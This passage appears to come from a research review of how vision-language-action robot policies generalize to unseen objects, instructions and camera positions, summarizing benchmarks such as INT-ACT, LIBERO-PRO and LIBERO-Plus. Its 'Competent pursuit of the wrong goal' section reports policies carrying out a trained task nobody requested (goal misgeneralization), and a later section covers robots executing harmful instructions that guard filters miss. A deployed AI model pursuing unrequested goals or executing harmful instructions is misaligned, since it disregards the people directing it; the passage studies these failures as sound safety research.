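The strongest support for Fang and colleagues' conclusion comes from tasks in which the correct movement stays the same. In one, they replaced the spoon's name with a description of its appearance. The fine-tuned π0 still brought the gripper to the spoon in 92% of rollouts, compared with 96% before, but its grasp rate fell from 67% to 15% and its success rate from 46% to 6%. The spoon was as easy to grip as before, so the new wording must have disrupted the movement itself. Changing an object's destination can also disrupt the movement. The policy grasped the nut in 60% of rollouts when the nut had to go on a plate and in 19% when it had to go on a wheel.

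Rewording the verb lowered the fine-tuned π0's success rate from 47.6% to 38.5%. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on paraphrased instructions to see whether more varied language in training would help. New verbs no longer affected where its gripper went (98.6% with either wording), but its success rate still fell from 56.6% to 45.1%. Magma's success rate fell only about two points with new verbs, though it started at just 29.2%. Fang and colleagues tentatively attribute this small drop to Magma's co-training.

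Clutter had a similar effect. In five of the six tasks with distractors, the fine-tuned π0 reached the correct object about 99% of the time with or without them, and grasped it slightly more often with them. Its success rate still fell from 44% to 30%, so the losses again came after the grasp. In one of these tasks, putting the Coke can on the plate, the policy reached the can in 99% of rollouts with distractors, although the can appears nowhere in BridgeV2. This is better evidence of recognition than the high intention rates in the uncluttered scenes, which contain only the two objects named in the instruction and so have little to confuse the policy.

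The sixth task told the robot to put the orange juice on the plate, and the researchers had placed an orange nearby. Every policy did much worse. The fine-tuned π0's intention rate fell from 88% to 1%, and in 78% of rollouts it moved some object other than the juice. SpatialVLA fell from 100% to 0% and Magma from 100% to 25%. The task also distorts the averages. For instructions with a negation, such as telling the robot which object not to move, the fine-tuned π0's intention rate fell from 96% to 72%, but it would have been 95% without the orange juice task.

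Two changes that are mostly harmless to a policy's intention on their own can do more harm together. For example, Fang and colleagues called a carrot the rabbit's favorite vegetable, then added a toy rabbit to the scene.

| Task with the carrot | Fine-tuned π0 reached the carrot (%) | Fine-tuned π0 moved a wrong object (%) | Fine-tuned π0 success (%) | BridgeV2-only π0 success (%) | Magma success (%) |
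|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 100 | 0 | 36 | 54 | 25 |
| Distractors | 100 | 0 | 22 | 54 | 24 |
| "Rabbit's favorite vegetable" | 88 | 3 | 8 | 29 | 28 |
| The same words, with the toy rabbit | 33 | 51 | 0 | 25 | 33 |

The word "rabbit" apparently led the fine-tuned π0 to the toy. The BridgeV2-only version moved a wrong object in 18% of rollouts, and Magma did so in none. Fang and colleagues also gave the first camera frame to PaliGemma, the VLM inside π0, and asked it about the description. It could identify the carrot, so they concluded that training on actions had damaged this ability.

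That conclusion fits what Driess and colleagues, among others, found about forgetting, but two sets of questions are weak evidence for it. Answering a question about a picture is also easier than acting on the answer, because nothing biases the model toward objects that robots often pick up. Magma's result is encouraging for co-training, but Magma moved a wrong object in about 70% of rollouts in a similar task with the orange juice.

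### More robot data, worse policy

The two versions of π0 have the same VLM and architecture, and both trained on BridgeV2 for up to 15 epochs with the same learning rate and batch size. The fine-tuned version had also trained on about 10,000 hours of other robot recordings, yet it succeeded in 30.4% of rollouts, compared with 48.9% for the other version. This is the opposite of what we would expect if diverse robot data widened generalization.

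The leading version was ahead mostly because it was better at this robot's tasks in general, since the two versions were about equally robust. From the four original tasks to the whole suite, the odds of success fell to 48% of their starting value for the fine-tuned version and to 45% for the BridgeV2-only version.

There are several possible reasons for that, and the experiment can't separate them:

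- The released π0 represents body states and actions as 32 numbers so that it can control many robots, and BridgeV2 needs only seven. The BridgeV2-only version used seven, without padding, and Fang and colleagues report that this improved performance.
- Movements learned on other robots may interfere with learning this one, especially over a fairly short period of fine-tuning.
- The longer robot training may have eroded more of PaliGemma's knowledge. The rabbit task points this way, although the BridgeV2-only version did no better with the orange juice.
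- Success rates vary a great deal between training runs of the same policy, and the three seeds in INT-ACT repeat the rollouts, not the training.

The paper's summary table also contains two misprints that affect this comparison. For tasks where both objects are new, it lists the BridgeV2-only version's success rate as 75.7%, which is its grasp rate. That version's success rates on the individual tasks average 55.9%. For tasks with distractors, the table lists the fine-tuned version's 25.2% for both versions, but the BridgeV2-only version's individual results average 40.6%. The overall averages agree with the individual results.

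The BridgeV2-only version is more useful for tracing where generalization comes from. All of its robot data comes from BridgeV2, so anything it learned about the name and appearance of an object missing from that dataset has to come from PaliGemma's pretraining. When the object to be picked up was new, the policy reached it in 91% of rollouts and succeeded in 66%. Web pretraining thus seems to be enough for finding many unfamiliar objects.

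### What Octo can and can't show

Octo looks like the missing control, because it has no VLM and its intention rate, the share of rollouts in which it reaches the right object, falls steeply when objects are new. Octo Base, the larger version, reached the right object in 75% of rollouts on the original tasks but in only 35% when the object to pick up was new. It reached the Coke can in 67% of rollouts, the orange juice in 7% and the nut in 6%. All the VLM-based policies reached the nut every time and the orange juice in 65% to 100% of rollouts.

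The contrast is suggestive, but Octo also differs in almost every other way. Its two versions have 27 and 93 million parameters, while π0 has more than 3 billion. Fang and colleagues ran Octo without fine-tuning it on BridgeV2 because it had done slightly better that way in preliminary trials. Its success rate on the original tasks was only 8.3%, which left little room for a drop, so its success rates are almost no evidence about robustness. Its intention rates are more informative, but they could be low because of the small network, the separate text and image encoders, or the lack of web pretraining.

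A cleaner control would train π0's architecture on BridgeV2 from random weights and test it on the new objects. Zhang and colleagues did this training with the PaliGemma network, but tested it only on familiar objects. The closest test on unseen objects used the 5B RT-2 trained from random weights. It failed on nearly all of them, but it had trouble learning the tasks at all.

### A newer policy on a physical robot

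INT-ACT exists only in simulation, and its policies date from 2025 or earlier. For *Qwen-VLA*, the Qwen team attached an action expert with 1.15 billion parameters to a 4B VLM and trained it on a much wider mixture of data. About three-quarters of the mixture was robot manipulation, from more than 10,000 hours of public recordings and over 1,000 hours of the team's own. The rest included human first-person video, navigation and image-text data. The team then fine-tuned the policy on its own demonstrations for a physical two-armed ALOHA robot and reports an average success rate of 76.9% in out-of-distribution tests on that robot.

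The 76.9% comes from tests that varied the scene's layout, background and lighting as well as the objects, so it isn't a success rate for unseen objects alone. Gao and colleagues found that success on one kind of shift barely predicted success on another. An object missing from the ALOHA demonstrations may still appear in one of the public robot datasets in the training mixture, which include BridgeV2, DROID and RT-1's data, so the 76.9% can't show how much web pretraining contributed.

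Qwen-VLA's training is more relevant to handling objects than to finding the right one. Before its action expert received any images, it learned to produce movements from text alone, mostly from about 7.2 million simulated trajectories on six kinds of robot arm. A final stage used reinforcement learning in SimplerEnv and rewarded only task completion, which behavior cloning doesn't optimize directly. Success on SimplerEnv's BridgeV2-style tasks rose from 64.3% after pretraining to 73.7% after supervised fine-tuning and this final stage. Because the policy was trained in the same simulator used to test it, the gain is weak evidence about performance on new objects. But nearly half of the fine-tuned π0's failures in INT-ACT occurred in tasks with only familiar objects, and this kind of training may prevent some of them.

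## Unseen instructions: following the words or repeating a trained task

Even with familiar objects, a policy can fail by skillfully doing a task that nobody asked for. This seldom shows up in ordinary success rates, because the policy can often infer the task from the test scene alone. If every demonstration that starts with a closed cabinet ends with the cabinet open, a policy can learn to open cabinets without using the instruction.

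### When the image gives away the task

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the problem in terms of information. Let $s$ be the scene in the camera image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The amount that the action reveals about the instruction, beyond what the image already reveals, is written $I(a; \ell \mid s)$ and has an upper limit:

$$I(a; \ell \mid s) \le H(\ell \mid s)$$

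Here $H(\ell \mid s)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If each scene appears with only one task, this is close to zero, and the demonstrations contain almost no cases where two instructions lead to different movements in the same scene. Behavior cloning then does little to train the policy to use the words.

Lian and colleagues trained a policy built on Qwen3-VL-4B twice, once normally and once with every instruction hidden. Over 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, the normal policy succeeded 47.8% of the time and the policy without instructions 44.6%. The result shows that these tasks barely require language, but not that the normal policy ignores its instructions, because the two policies were trained separately.

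Hiding the instruction only at test time shows how a normally trained policy behaves without it. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, did this on LIBERO with three published policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, the version of OpenVLA trained with Kim and colleagues' recipe. The table combines their success rates, in percent, with LIBERO success rates from Lian and colleagues.

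| Policy | Instruction hidden | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' baseline | never | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| The same design | in training and testing | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | in testing only | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | in testing only | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0 | in testing only | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

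With their instructions, the three published policies had average success rates between 94% and 97%. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so a policy that always did the same task would succeed about one time in ten. Most of these policies did roughly that well when given empty instructions. In the other suites, the image is enough to indicate the task, and OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without instructions. π0's success rate fell much more there, either because it relies more on the words or because an empty instruction is itself unfamiliar input that disrupts its movements.

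The shortcut is weaker in more varied data. Lian and colleagues also trained on the BridgeV2 and RT-1 data, where the policy without instructions had an action loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the normal policy. That is about 60% higher, so the instructions evidently helped predict the recorded actions, although the paper calls the two losses comparable. In SimplerEnv, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded.

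### Nonsense instructions, missing targets and swapped objects

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how little LIBERO's standard tests require. It altered a task by moving the target, removing it, replacing it with an unrelated object, or turning the instruction into nonsense. The arm followed nearly the same path each time, even when there was nothing to pick up.

The LIBERO-PRO benchmark changes the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. The new tasks use only objects and actions that appear in the training set. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the objects were moved, although both score above 90% on the standard version. π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, but on individual tasks it tended to succeed almost always or almost never. It put the cream cheese in the bowl in 98% of rollouts and never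 put the bowl on the plate.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code that makes the first scores for new wordings and new tasks unreliable. In both tests, the code took the instruction from a file name that still contained the original wording. Policies looked immune to rewording because they never received the new wording. They looked almost incapable of new tasks because they were told to do the old task while the simulator checked for the new one. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. It is unclear whether it also affected the tests with nonsense instructions, so the tests with hidden instructions are firmer evidence that policies can act without meaningful words.

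Chen and colleagues corrected the code and retested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 policy with 500 rollouts per suite and condition. The table shows their results averaged over the four suites.

| Success (%) | Standard | Reworded | Object looks different | Objects swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96 | 96 | 87 | 27 | 26 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 93 | 92 | 77 | 1 | 20 |

They call a change a *nuisance* if the old movement still works and *counterfactual* if the task now requires a different one. Both policies withstand nuisances but mostly fail under counterfactual changes, so averaging over the columns would hide this difference. The new tasks are feasible. On the Object suite, a simple program given the objects' true positions completed 90 of 100 new tasks, while π0.5 completed 11%.

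### A different task in a familiar scene

LIBERO-CF, a benchmark by Fang, Feng and colleagues, keeps LIBERO's layouts and gives a different feasible instruction, whereas LIBERO-PRO's new tasks come with new sets of objects. LIBERO-CF's 50 tasks cover objects that were previously part of the background, other objects of the kind seen in training, longer sequences with new targets, and objects absent from the fine-tuning data. For each rollout, the team recorded whether the gripper touched the instructed object, whether the policy completed the instructed task, and whether it completed the scene's original training task instead.

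| Policy | Touched the instructed object (%) | Completed the instructed task (%) | Completed the training task instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The last column distinguishes this failure from poor motor control. π0.5 completed a task in about three-quarters of the rollouts, but usually the wrong one. OpenVLA-OFT did best with no instruction and worst when the instruction changed.

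To check whether the trained object was attracting the policies, Fang, Feng and colleagues removed it from the scenes of one suite. Average success at the instructed task across the three policies rose from 20% to 40%. Some of this gain could come from having fewer objects in the way, but π0.5's grasps are also consistent with an attraction to the trained object. When the instruction was changed, π0.5 split its grasps between the instructed object and the trained one, and when there was no instruction, it grasped mostly around the trained one.

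### Words that select a memorized movement

These results suggest that policies neglect language. Chen and colleagues argue that the failure is more specific, and call it *instruction-action binding*. In their account, the words select one of the movements that the policy learned in training, and the camera images then guide that movement, but the policy does not combine the words with the scene to work out what the task now requires. They contrast two idealized policies:

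$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi\big(a \mid g(s, r(\ell))\big), \qquad \pi_{\text{lookup}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi\big(a \mid k(\ell)\big)$$

The grounded policy identifies what the instruction refers to, $r(\ell)$, finds it in the scene $s$ and acts on the result. The lookup policy finds $k(\ell)$, the training instruction most similar to the new one, and performs the movement demonstrated for it. If all the demonstrations of each instruction show nearly the same movement, both policies fit the training data equally well, so the wording itself becomes a shortcut.

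Chen and colleagues compared these accounts with the behavior of fine-tuned policies. They altered the instruction or the scene in 381 rollouts of π0.5, and an annotator compared each video with the original task, the requested task and the other demonstrated tasks. The policy followed the change, or nearly did, in 27% of rollouts. It repeated the original task in 52%, did another demonstrated task in 15% and mixed pieces of several tasks in 1%. Only 4% ended in incoherent movement. A second annotator labeled 117 of the videos and agreed with the first in 91% of cases on whether the policy had fallen back on familiar behavior. GR00T-N1.7 behaved similarly in the same tests, falling back on familiar behavior in 73% of rollouts and following the change in 14%.

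The rollouts in which π0.5 switched to another demonstrated task are the best evidence for the lookup account. When one instruction in the Goal suite changed in several respects at once, the policy did a different trained task in 21 of 30 rollouts. A policy that ignored language would not be expected to switch. But 44 of the 59 switches occurred in the Goal suite, where training forces the policy to use the words. In the other three suites, the policy switched in only 15 of 261 rollouts, and a policy that ignored the words would also repeat the original task. The policy therefore probably binds trained tasks to both the words and the scene, with the training data determining which dominates.

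In the Object suite, π0.5 followed the target in 25 of 30 rollouts when it was moved by 10 cm, so the policy is not simply replaying fixed coordinates. But when the target swapped places with another object, the policy still went to the target's usual place in 25 of 30. Chen and colleagues then combined the two changes by putting another object in the target's usual place and shifting that object by 10 cm. In all nine rollouts, π0.5 tracked the wrong object to its new position and picked it up, which shows that it could use vision to correct its reach but did not correct its choice of object.

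### Changing the policy's internal state

Videos of rollouts don't show why a policy chooses a task. In π0.5, as in π0, the action expert receives the scene and the instruction through the backbone's keys and values. Chen and colleagues took 45 Goal rollouts in which the policy had switched to another trained task. For each one, they computed the final layer's keys and values for the altered instruction and for each of the ten training instructions, always with the same image. In 34 of the 45 rollouts, the training instruction with the most similar keys and values was the one for the task the policy had performed. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified the task in 22 rollouts, and guessing would identify it in four or five.

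This similarity could be a by-product, so they also tested the effect of changing the internal state. They used pairs of Object tasks in which both targets were in the scene. At every step, they replaced the keys and values with ones computed from the other task's first image and instruction, while the actual scene and instruction stayed the same. The arm ended closer to the other task's target in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. For GR00T-N1.7, they replaced the features that its action head takes as input, and the count was 121 of 200.

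Neither policy completed the other task in any rollout, but the replaced state came from a single image of a different scene, so the action expert no longer had current visual information about the hand's position. The replacement also contained visual information, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that the words redirected the arm. Two smaller tests separate the effects of the words and the image. When only the instruction changed, the predicted movement shifted toward the demonstrated movement of the substituted task (cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for other tasks), although the shifts were small. In policies for a physical UR5e arm, substituting the instruction redirected the predicted movement in about three-quarters of 48 cases, while substituting the image did so in about a fifth. These policies were clearly sensitive to words, even where they failed to use them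 correctly.

### Amplifying the instruction at run time

*Counterfactual action guidance*, from Fang, Feng and colleagues, changes how a finished policy is run. It predicts the next actions twice, once with the instruction ($a_{\text{cond}}$) and once without ($a_{\text{uncond}}$), and exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

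With $\omega = 1$ this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the policy would move the hand 4 cm to the left, toward the usual object, if given only the image, and 1 cm to the left if also given the instruction. With $\omega = 1.5$, it moves the hand 0.5 cm to the right. Fang, Feng and colleagues used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the image. Larger values weaken the shortcut further but make the movements less accurate.

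The prediction without an instruction can come from the same policy with the words removed, which needs no training, or from a second model trained without language. On LIBERO-CF, using the same policy raised π0.5's success at the instructed task from 13.2% to 16.8%, and using the second model raised it to 21.7%. The second model also cut the share of rollouts in which π0.5 completed the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Guidance reduced wrong tasks much more than it increased correct ones, as one would expect if π0.5 often lacked the movement for the new task. Fang, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that guidance cannot create a missing skill.

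They also tested π0.5 on a physical arm with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one of each alternative. Guidance raised success by 17.2 points on average. The policy grasped a cube and a basketball that were absent from the fine-tuning data in 50% and 60% of rollouts even without guidance, and four of its five failures with the cube came from following the wrong task. On four alternative tasks, they varied how many demonstrations each one had, with ten rollouts per task:

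| Demonstrations per alternative task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of each alternative helped more than guidance did, so collecting a few is the better first step when possible. Guidance gives some improvement at every level, but it adds about 50 milliseconds to each prediction and, with the second model, nearly doubles GPU memory use.

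### Training the policy to depend on the words

The method of Lian and colleagues, also called LangForce, works during training and needs no new data. It begins by splitting the policy with Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \ell) = p(a \mid s)\,\frac{p(\ell \mid s, a)}{p(\ell \mid s)}$$

The term $p(a \mid s)$ describes which actions are likely in this scene whatever the instruction, and $p(\ell \mid s, a)$ describes how well an action explains the instruction. Dividing by $p(a \mid s)$ and taking logarithms gives the quantity that the method tries to increase:

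$$\log p(\ell \mid s, a) - \log p(\ell \mid s)$$

It is large when the action fits the instruction better than the scene alone would suggest. The method estimates it with 64 learnable tokens, placed in the VLM's input, that are the only thing the action head can read:

1. In one pass, the tokens come after the image but before the instruction. The VLM processes its input from left to right, so the tokens can only summarize the image. The action head learns what the scene suggests, and the gradient of its loss stops before the backbone.
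2. In another pass, the tokens come after the instruction and summarize both. The action head learns the demonstrated action from them, and the robot uses only this pass at run time.
3. An extra loss rewards the model for predicting the words of the instruction from the image and the tokens of the first pass.

On SimplerEnv's BridgeV2-style tasks, the ordinary policy averaged 55.2%, the policy with only the extra tokens 57.5% and the full method 66.5%, over 480 rollouts. On the RoboCasa tasks, the full method reached 52.6% and the ordinary policy 47.8%. With a physical arm, the full method picked up a block of an untrained color in nine of 30 rollouts, while the ordinary policy did so in two.

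The explanation is less convincing than the gains. The tokens in the extra loss see only the image, so they add no information about the instruction, and training can't change the term $\log p(\ell \mid s)$. The extra loss therefore amounts to guessing the instruction from the image, which is close to co-training on captions. That could help by keeping the VLM's language ability in use, and Lian and colleagues report that their policy can still hold a conversation while the ordinary one produces gibberish. SimplerEnv's uncluttered scenes are also a poor test of instruction following. The colored blocks test it more directly, but the numbers are small.

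### Demonstrations in which the words are not enough

Lian and colleagues themselves regard better data as the fundamental solution, and recommend recording scenes in which several tasks are possible. Chen and colleagues recommend the reverse as well: the same instruction in scenes that require different movements. A lookup policy can't fit such data, because it has only one movement per instruction. Their method, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, uses pairs of demonstrations with the same instruction $\ell$ but different scenes $s, s'$ and actions $a, a'$, and trains on both halves in the same update:

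$$L_{\text{ECT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_\theta(s, \ell, a) + L_\theta(s', \ell, a')\big]$$

Here $L_\theta$ is the usual behavior-cloning loss. In LIBERO, they made the second half by mirroring or shifting the scene and the hand's path, then replayed the new path in the simulator and kept it only if it completed the task.

Their first attempt on the Object suite, mirroring the scenes front to back, cut success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. This mirroring changes the required movement but leaves the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image, so the instruction no longer determined the movement and the policy could not infer it from the image either. Mirroring left to right, or adding a shift, solved this.

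They trained π0.5 with its language model frozen, using three random seeds for each version. With the original data, average success on LIBERO-PRO's swapped objects was 36%. The new demonstrations alone raised it to 56%, and training on them in pairs raised it to 59%. Success on new tasks rose from 21% to 30% with the new demonstrations alone and to 28% with pairing. Using all of the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them did not help, and success on swapped objects and new tasks remained at least 34 points below success on the standard tasks.

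Pairing mattered more in CALVIN, whose training scenes already have the drawer, slider and switch in different positions. Without any added data, pairing raised the share of sequences in which the policy completed all five tasks from 58% to 76%, although each version was trained only once. On a physical UR5e arm, Chen and colleagues recorded 400 demonstrations either in one layout or spread over four. With objects in untrained positions, the policies succeeded in 3 of 40 rollouts after training on one layout, 30 after training on four, and 35 after training on four with pairing. The large gain may come more from the varied positions than from any change in how the policy uses language.

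In a further test, retraining helped mainly with new destinations. When the instruction named a new destination, the original π0.5 still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 rollouts, while the retrained policy did so in 3. When the instruction named a new object to pick up, both policies usually picked up the black bowl, which every instruction in that suite mentions. The added demonstrations had varied the destinations but never the object, so the policy learned to attend to the destination word but not the object word. Across all 381 rollouts with altered instructions, the retrained policy followed the change in 48%.

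### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the AI safety term *goal misgeneralization* as an agent retaining its capabilities out of distribution but pursuing the wrong goal. In their best-known example, an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea to learning systems in general and stress that it can happen even when the designers specify the goal correctly, because a wrong goal can also produce good behavior in training.

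Many of the robot failures fit this definition well. The demonstrations were correct, and on nearly all of them, doing the scene's usual task or the task with the most similar wording would produce the same actions as following the instruction. π0.5 also kept its skill, cleanly completing the old task in most LIBERO-CF rollouts. The nine rollouts in which it tracked the wrong object to a new position fit especially well, because it adjusted its movement to pursue a goal that nobody had requested.

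The word "goal" fits less well when the movement doesn't depend on reaching anything. An arm that goes through the motions of picking up an object that isn't there is better described as repeating a movement. Some rollouts also combined pieces of different tasks, and a policy that follows the destination in an instruction but not the object name doesn't seem to have one coherent goal. "Goal" is therefore a useful description of which task the policy carries out, but these experiments don't show that the policy represents an aim and plans toward it.

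### Instructions that a robot should not carry out

Sometimes a robot should respond to an instruction by doing nothing, because the task is impossible or would hurt someone. Behavior cloning is poorly suited to teaching this, since nearly every demonstration shows a person doing the task. The arm that kept reaching for a missing target had been given an impossible instruction, and the policies that carried on without an instruction show the same tendency to act.

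There is little evidence on whether a VLM's judgment of harm still affects what a robot does once the VLM is built into a policy. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025), tests whether models can judge which robot behaviors are undesirable. It tests only answers to questions, so a policy built from a model that answers well might still carry out a harmful instruction. The judgment of harm could be lost before it affects the action, as the meaning of "rabbit's favorite vegetable" seemed to be in INT-ACT, but that is an inference from a different kind of knowledge.

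*HazardArena* (2026) studies whether policies can tell actions they are able to carry out from actions they should refuse, and describes the answer as still unclear for current VLAs. It also notes that earlier tests rarely separated safety from ability. A robot that fails to put a knife in a dangerous place may have refused, or it may just be bad at handling knives, so a fair test needs a harmless version of the same movement. The paper examines two remedies, a separate VLM that checks for danger at run time and extra fine-tuning on demonstrations of refusal.

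A filter that reads only the instruction can miss danger that lies in the scene or is implied by harmless-sounding words. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) focuses on such implied harm. Refusing is also harder for a robot than for a chatbot, which can simply decline to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) gives the example of a robot holding a bottle it must not put down. The robot has to keep hold of the bottle even after it abandons the task.

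## Moved objects, moved cameras and memorized positions

Changes in position are a harder test than changes in appearance, because a policy can ignore a repainted wall but will miss if it ignores a moved cup or camera. When another object swapped places with the target, π0.5 usually went to where the target had been in training.

The geometry shows what has to change in each case. Let $X$ be the cup's position measured from the robot's base. The cup appears in the image at the pixel $(u, v)$ given by

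$$\lambda\,(u, v, 1)^\top = K\,(R X + t)$$

where $K$ describes the lens, $R$ and $t$ are the camera's orientation and position relative to the robot (its *extrinsics*), and $\lambda$ is the cup's distance along the camera's line of sight. The policy receives pixels and has to bring the hand to $X$. Moving the cup changes $X$, so both the image and the correct movement change. Moving the camera changes $R$ and $t$ but leaves $X$ alone, so the correct movement stays the same but the policy has to compute it differently from the image. Starting the arm in another pose changes only the path to $X$.

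If every training image comes from one fixed camera, the policy can build the rotation $R$ and translation $t$ between the camera and robot frames into its weights. If the camera later turns so that the cup appears further left in the image, such a policy reaches too far to the left.

### Before and after in LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested policies that already succeeded on LIBERO after changing one of seven things in the scenes. They moved the external camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turned it by 2° to 10°. They changed the layout by adding unfamiliar objects or by moving and rotating the target, and they added noise by blurring or fogging the images.

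In a first round of tests on ten policies, a moved camera lowered success by 62 percentage points on average and a new starting pose by 60. Noisy images lowered success by 40 points, new lighting and new layouts by about 30 each, reworded instructions by 25, and new backgrounds by 23.

*LIBERO-Plus* started from 14,000 candidate tasks and dropped those that all or most of the tested policies had solved, leaving 10,030 in the final benchmark. The table combines success rates in percent from this version with newer results from *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces a world-action model of the same name. The altered conditions are ordered from left to right, from least to most damaging in the first round.

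| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Background | Wording | Lighting | Layout | Noise | Starting pose | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 93.3 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 31.9 | 56.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 10.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 81.0 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 31.9 | 21.2 | 46.2 | 1.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 68.8 | 74.4 | 21.6 | 65.1 |
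| π0 | 94.2 | 81.4 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 68.9 | 79.0 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| π0, rerun | 91.3 | 84.1 | 63.5 | 89.3 | 76.4 | 80.1 | 40.8 | 61.0 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 96.0 | 75.7 | 88.2 | 71.8 | 62.7 | 89.7 | 23.4 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 88.9 | 81.7 | 96.5 | 82.2 | 92.7 | 63.3 | 75.8 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 77.5 | 75.4 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 60.9 |

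OpenVLA-OFT lost only 4 points with new backgrounds and 8 with new lighting, but it lost 41 when the camera moved and 65 when the arm started in a different position. X-VLA collapsed when the camera moved but lost little when the starting pose changed, so the two geometric shifts test different abilities. π0.5 did not collapse under any shift, and its largest loss was 22 points.

The two runs of π0 differ by 3 points on standard LIBERO but by 47 when the camera is moved. Two runs of the same policy with similar scores in familiar conditions can therefore differ more under shift than most competing methods differ from each other.

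Totals are also unreliable. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% over all the altered tasks, ahead of π0.5's 85.7%, but weighting its seven scores by the number of tasks of each kind gives about 83%. The same calculation reproduces π0.5's total, so π0.5 probably still leads that table. *Flex-π* (2026), a paper on another world-action model, reports about 89%.

Some policies withstand a moved camera partly because they also have a camera on the wrist. Fei and colleagues moved only the outside camera, so the wrist view stayed familiar. After the move, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 56.4% with the wrist camera and 10.4% without it. When the researchers blacked out the outside view, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts. With both views black, success was close to zero.

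The layout column combines two different tests, adding objects and moving the target. Several policies, including π0, lost little when Fei and colleagues added objects but a lot when they moved the target. The moved targets kept the spatial relations mentioned in the instruction, such as "next to the cookie box". π0.5 scored 85.7% on this column but failed most of Chen and colleagues' tests with swapped objects. Swapping puts a different object in the target's usual place, which adding clutter or shifting the target does not.

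### Several changes at once

To measure how such changes combine, Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of six kinds of change, with 2,000 rollouts for each condition. Let $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ be the success rates under each change alone, $s_{11}$ the rate under both and $s_{00}$ the rate under neither. Their measure of interaction simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{(s_{00} + s_{10} + s_{01} + s_{11})^2}$$

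The measure is zero when the effects of the two changes multiply. For example, if one change preserves 80% of the usual successes and the other preserves 50%, both together should preserve 40%. The measured values were consistently negative, so the combinations did worse than multiplying the separate effects would predict.

*LIBERO-X*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, builds the accumulation into its design. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LIBERO-X*, defined five levels, each of which keeps the changes of the level below:

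1. Objects shift slightly.
2. Objects shift further.
3. Objects trade places, and irrelevant ones appear.
4. Colors, textures and sizes change, and some targets are unfamiliar.
5. The instruction is reworded.

They also recorded new training data, because most LIBERO scenes have only one or a few tasks, with very similar movements. People used virtual reality to steer the simulated robot through 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, an average of six tasks per scene. The table shows success rates in percent after fine-tuning on these demonstrations.

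| Level | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.5 | X-VLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2 | 43.3 | 30.1 | 29.4 | 29.0 |
| 2 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 21.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 36.0 | 18.7 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 24.1 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

Rearranging the objects caused the largest relative drop in success. The average fell 43% between Levels 2 and 3, from 29.6% to 17.0%, and no other step reduced it by more than about a third. Wang and colleagues call the drop from rewording modest because it is only 3.3 points, but the average was 11.5% before that step, so rewording reduced it by more than a quarter.

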